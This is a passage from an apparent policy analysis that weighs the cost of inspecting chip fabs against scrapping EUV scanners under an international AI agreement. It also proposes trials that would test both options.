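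### Keeping the machines under inspection

Scher and colleagues would leave fabs open under monitoring, partly because the right to make and own AI chips gives countries a reason to join. Scrapping the scanners would remove that reason, so the agreement would have to pay for another incentive. Koopmanschap and Barten support the feasibility of the monitoring plan, because there are so few fabs, packaging plants and memory makers that governments could halt production altogether if monitoring failed.

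Monitoring would also cost far less than replacing the scanners. If 50 sites each had 40 inspectors costing €250,000 a year, inspections would cost €500 million a year. Discounted at 3%, a rate a government might pay to borrow, ten years of inspections would cost about €4.3 billion, roughly a twentieth of the cost of replacing every EUV scanner. The numbers of sites and inspectors are guesses, but if both were doubled, monitoring would still cost only about a fifth as much as replacement.

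Scrapping buys a longer warning if a country breaks the agreement. It is worth the extra money when

fall in the chance of a successful breach × harm from a breach > extra cost

If governments put the harm from a successful breach at €10 trillion, the extra €76 billion is worth paying once scrapping lowers the chance of such a breach by about 0.8 percentage points. If they had to cover lost profits of €340 billion, scrapping would need to lower that chance by about 3.4 points. Either price would be acceptable to someone who thinks a breach could cause human extinction, but not to someone who doubts the danger. Neither figure includes what everyone else loses when advanced chips become scarce.

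This assessment would change if AI developers learned to train dangerous systems with far fewer chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect controls on fabs to weaken in that case, because a small hidden fab might make enough chips. But destroying the known scanners would not help anyone find a hidden fab.

### Evidence that would help to decide

Governments could find out what price owners would accept by inviting bids for ten early EUV scanners in a trial purchase and comparing the offers with replacement value. If owners asked for close to €240 million, paying in full would look practical, but if they asked for €1 billion, only a government order would work. The trial would have to be a surprise, or firms would keep old machines running to sell them.

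Researchers could use maintenance records to test the claim about a servicing ban. Since October 2022, American rules have barred American staff from supporting China's most advanced fabs. If the scanners there have broken down more often than similar ones elsewhere, a wider ban would probably be effective. ASML has the data, but it has a commercial interest in the answer.

A friendly government could test monitoring by letting inspectors into a working fab and asking its engineers to try to make a batch of AI chips unnoticed. If inspectors missed several batches in twenty attempts, the case for scrapping would be much stronger. The case also depends on how many usable immersion scanners Chinese firms deliver over the next few years. Scrapping China's foreign machines would give decades of warning if those firms delivered five a year, but only a few years if they delivered a hundred, in which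 case the agreement would have to limit the Chinese toolmakers first.
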